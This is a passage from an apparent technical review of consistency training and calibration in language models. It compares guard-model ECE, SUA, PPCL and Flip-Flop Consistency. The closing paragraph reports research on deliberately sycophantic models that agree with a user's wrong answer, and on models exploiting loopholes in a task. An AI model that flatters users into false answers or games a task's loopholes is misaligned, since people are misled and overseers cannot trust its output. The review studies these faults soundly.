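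Temperature scaling alone gives a lower ECE than consistency training alone for all six guard models. The two are nearly equal on LLaMA Guard, and temperature scaling is clearly better on ShieldGemma. Unlike consistency training, however, temperature scaling needs labelled data.

Combining consistency training with temperature scaling gives the lowest ECE for every guard model except Granite 2B, which has its lowest ECE with neither method. Average ECE is 0.201 with temperature scaling alone and 0.135 with both methods. This difference is the study's best evidence that consistency training improves calibration beyond what temperature scaling can achieve.

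But the temperature limit of 5 may explain part of this advantage. Without consistency training, the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models all reached the limit, so their best temperature was probably higher. Consistency training had already made these models less confident, so the limit restricted scaling less. The limit did not affect the Granite models. Adding consistency training to temperature scaling lowers ECE from 0.087 to 0.045 for the 8B Granite model but raises it from 0.056 to 0.073 for the 2B model.

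Both ShieldGemma models classified only about 48% of the benchmark correctly, slightly worse than guessing between two classes. Lowering their confidence towards 0.5 would greatly reduce ECE without making their answers any better, so their results are weak evidence about whether their confidence is useful.

### Is there a fundamental link between consistency and calibration?

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that there is a "fundamental connection" between consistency and calibration, and that models with consistent behaviour tend to be well calibrated, and vice versa. They measure consistency with a flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. They compute this rate separately for responses that score as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe, and average the three rates.

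Greater consistency does not always improve calibration. The Granite models' average flip rates fell from 28% to 15% (2B) and from 28% to 9% (8B), but their ECE rose. The mean target also reduced flips without improving average ECE.

The untrained guard models don't clearly show the link between consistency and calibration either. Among responses that scored below 0.5, Granite 8B tied with LLaMA Guard 1B for the highest flip rate of the six models, 80%. Among responses that scored at least 0.5, Granite 2B had the highest rate, 4.3%. Yet these two Granite models had the lowest ECEs. They were also the most consistent when flip rates were averaged over the three score ranges, so whether the link appears also depends on how one counts flips.

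Temperature scaling lowered ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35% to 1%, but this drop does not support a two-way relationship. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it changed no decisions and only moved responses between the three ranges. At a temperature of 5, a response counts as confidently safe only if its original score was at least 0.996, and almost everything else becomes ambiguous. The ambiguous range then contains many responses that rarely flip, an effect Pinneri and Louizos explain in their appendix.

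The results for all six guard models fit a simpler explanation, which is that consistency training lowered their confidence. If the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For LLaMA Guard 1B, estimated confidence falls from 97% to 90% while accuracy rises from 68% to 72%, so lower confidence accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in ECE. Estimated confidence falls by 3 to 5 points for the other three LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models.

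The Granite models had little excess confidence before training. After training, their best temperatures were 0.75 and 0.57, so their predictions had become underconfident. For the 8B model, sharpening the predictions removed about two-thirds of the calibration error. Pulling disagreeing scores towards a common value makes the extreme ones less extreme, which helps an overconfident guard model but harms one whose confidence was already about right.

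Consistency also improved unevenly at the fixed threshold of 0.5. Averaged over the six guard models, the flip rate fell from 68% to 45% for responses scored as unsafe but rose from 1.6% to 2.6% for those scored as safe. In unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk, responses confidently scored as safe flipped more often for three guard models and less often for the other three.

### SUA's calibration experiments

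The SUA method of Hiremath and Hiremath combines a label loss with a consistency loss and a term that penalises the model for being sensitive to rewording when it expresses little uncertainty. They altered questions and texts by paraphrasing them, making small edits such as swapping in synonyms, and searching for changes that strongly affect the prediction. The table gives ECE on their three tasks.

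| Task | Standard | Adversarial training | Temperature scaling | SUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| Natural language inference | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.056 | 0.041 |
| Topic classification | 0.088 | 0.103 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

SUA has the lowest ECE on every task, but its lead over temperature scaling is only 0.013 to 0.015. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered inputs by 6 to 8 points but made calibration worse on all three tasks.

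An ablation on question answering separates SUA's two extra terms.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered inputs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss only | 0.742 | 0.618 | 0.142 |
| with consistency loss | 0.746 | 0.702 | 0.079 |
| with uncertainty term | 0.747 | 0.681 | 0.063 |
| with both | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.058 |

The consistency loss alone produces three-quarters of the improvement in ECE. Accuracy hardly changes, so if the model was overconfident throughout, nearly all of this improvement comes from lower confidence. SUA's unusual stop-gradient would be expected to lower confidence, because it pulls the clean prediction towards the less certain one. Adding the consistency loss to the uncertainty term lowers ECE by only 0.005 more than the uncertainty term alone. The ablation has no run that trains on the altered text with labels but no penalty, so it cannot rule out that the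 extra text alone would have helped.

These figures deserve little weight. Hiremath and Hiremath do not name the language model or the datasets, so nobody could repeat the experiments. They also do not report how much the results varied between runs, or say whether they measured ECE on clean or altered inputs.

They also state a theorem that high sensitivity combined with low uncertainty implies a large calibration error, which would support the link claimed in the guard-model study. The proof doesn't establish this, because at the decisive step it breaks off with "Wait—we note that" and then states the desired bound without deriving it. Such a bound is also doubtful. A model that is right on 99% of its test inputs at a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of zero on those inputs, however often its answers change when someone rewords them. The theorem's bound also subtracts a loosely defined error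 term, which could be large enough to make the bound hold in any such case.

### PPCL on unfamiliar tasks

PPCL trains on a clean prompt and an altered version, with a label loss on both and a JSD between their averaged token distributions:

$$L = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{altered}} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{JSD}(\bar p_{\text{clean}}, \bar p_{\text{altered}}).$$

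A proper control for the penalty would set $\lambda_3$ to zero, since the label loss already covers the altered prompts. In the retest, Sadrieh used three to fifteen human-written versions of each prompt, treated none of them as the clean one, and averaged the JSD over all pairs of versions. The closest control used batches built the same way but trained without the JSD. Four language models from the Llama and Qwen families were trained on dozens of datasets and then tested on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks.

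The results depended heavily on the language model. PPCL was the best method for the larger Llama model, in both answer quality and stability across prompts, but for both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single version of each prompt.

PPCL gave the Llama models closer agreement (a lower JSD) than any other method on new examples of familiar tasks, but not on unfamiliar tasks. Across the training methods, a lower JSD correlated with more stable answers on familiar tasks (a rank correlation of about 0.7) but not on unfamiliar ones (about 0). A calibration benefit that depends on agreement might also disappear on unfamiliar tasks. Sadrieh studied answer quality and prompt sensitivity rather than calibration, and tuned the penalty weight on only one of the four models, so a better weight might have improved the results.

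Sadrieh measures stability only on examples that the model can solve with at least one version of the prompt, because a model can be perfectly stable and always wrong.

### Flip-Flop Consistency and wrong majorities

Flip-Flop Consistency trains a language model without any labels. For each example, it works as follows:

1. Ask the question in 4 to 15 different ways and record the model's answers.
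2. If more than half of the answers agree, treat the majority answer as the correct label. Otherwise, skip the example.
3. Train the model to give this answer to every version of the question.
4. Use a JSD to bring the most confident majority predictions closer together, and a KL divergence to pull the other predictions towards their average.

Two features of this objective could cause overconfidence. Step 3 uses a hard label, as FixMatch does, so the loss keeps raising confidence even when all the predictions already agree. The KL divergence in step 4 runs in the direction that left the corrupted prediction most overconfident in the blurred-image example.

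Hejabi and colleagues say they did not evaluate calibration. With Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between versions rose by 11.6 points on average over 11 datasets, and F1 rose by 8.9. Before this training, the model's majority answers had an average F1 of only 59.5, so a model that learned to be nearly certain of them would probably be badly overconfident on many examples.

On some datasets, models became more consistent but less accurate. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen's agreement also rose on WiC and on a dataset about what pronouns refer to, while its F1 fell slightly on both. Hejabi and colleagues note that majority answers were least reliable on datasets like these.

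Consistency training can reinforce a model's existing errors. Africa and Mani show this most directly with models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. If a user suggested that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, such a model would tend to agree, although the right answer is 6. Training these models to treat prompts with a misleading cue like plain ones raised sycophancy by 10 points when it matched answers and by 19 points when it matched internal activations, because the answers to the plain prompts were often sycophantic too. The same methods greatly reduced another fault, the exploitation of loopholes in a task. In a comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1, other forms of consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in the base version but hardly at all in the instruction-tuned one. The measurements cover behaviour rather than confidence.
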